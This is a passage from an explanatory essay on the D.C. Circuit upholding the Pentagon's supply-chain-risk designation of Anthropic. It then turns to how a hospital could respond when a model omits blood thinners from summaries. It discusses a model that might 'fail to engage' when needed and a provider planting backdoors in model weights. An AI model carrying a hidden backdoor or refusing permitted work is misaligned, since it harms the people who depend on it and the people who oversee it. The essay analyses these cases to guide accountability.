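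The majority's practical argument is easier to accept. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas wrote that the department reasonably worried a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. A principled refusal during an attack could be as dangerous as sabotage for soldiers who depend on the system.

At the hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said she had seen no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to protect government systems against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being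 labelled a threat to national security.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, extends this objection to other industries. It asks whether a transport company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying, would also be a supply chain risk. In such cases the government would still have to show that exclusion was necessary, but the firm notes that the court quickly dismissed Anthropic's argument that milder measures were available.

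The courts also disagreed about the government's motives. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that it had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. Even under the majority's reading, the government's motive can make the designation unconstitutional, although the supplier's motive is irrelevant to whether it is a risk.

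Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on November 18. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

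The designation under the second law remains in force while the request is pending. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat it as binding, even though Lin permanently blocked the other designation. So a company that builds Claude into software for the department gains little from Anthropic's victory in California.

### When motive changes the right response

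The first steps after discovering a dangerous fault are the same whatever the provider intended. If the hospital's model starts leaving blood thinners out of summaries, the hospital should stop using it, find the affected patients and keep a copy of the exact file and the logs. Waiting to establish a motive would put more patients at risk. The hospital should also warn other users about the file, but it doesn't yet have grounds to accuse the laboratory of sabotage.

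Motive matters more for the repair. An honest laboratory can search its training data, compare the published file with its own copy and train a corrected version. If the fault is a natural trojan, training on a wider range of examples may fix it. A laboratory that planted the fault could offer the same help, but its corrected version might contain another backdoor. The hospital would then need a replacement from another provider, and would have to stop using other models built on the same weights.

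The hospital could reasonably keep working with a laboratory whose account a thief had used, if the laboratory explained how the thief got in and fixed the weakness. It might drop a well-meaning but careless laboratory that kept making the same mistake. Good intentions are a reason to give a provider another chance, but they don't make its next model reliable.

A provider that openly refuses certain uses presents a different problem, because the customer knows about the restriction in advance and can negotiate, test how the model behaves near the limit, or buy from somebody else. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The model is unsuitable for any task the restriction rules out, however good the provider's reasons. For other tasks, the customer has to judge whether the provider will keep to its stated limits or add new ones. The provider's record of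 announcing changes is better evidence of that than its motives.
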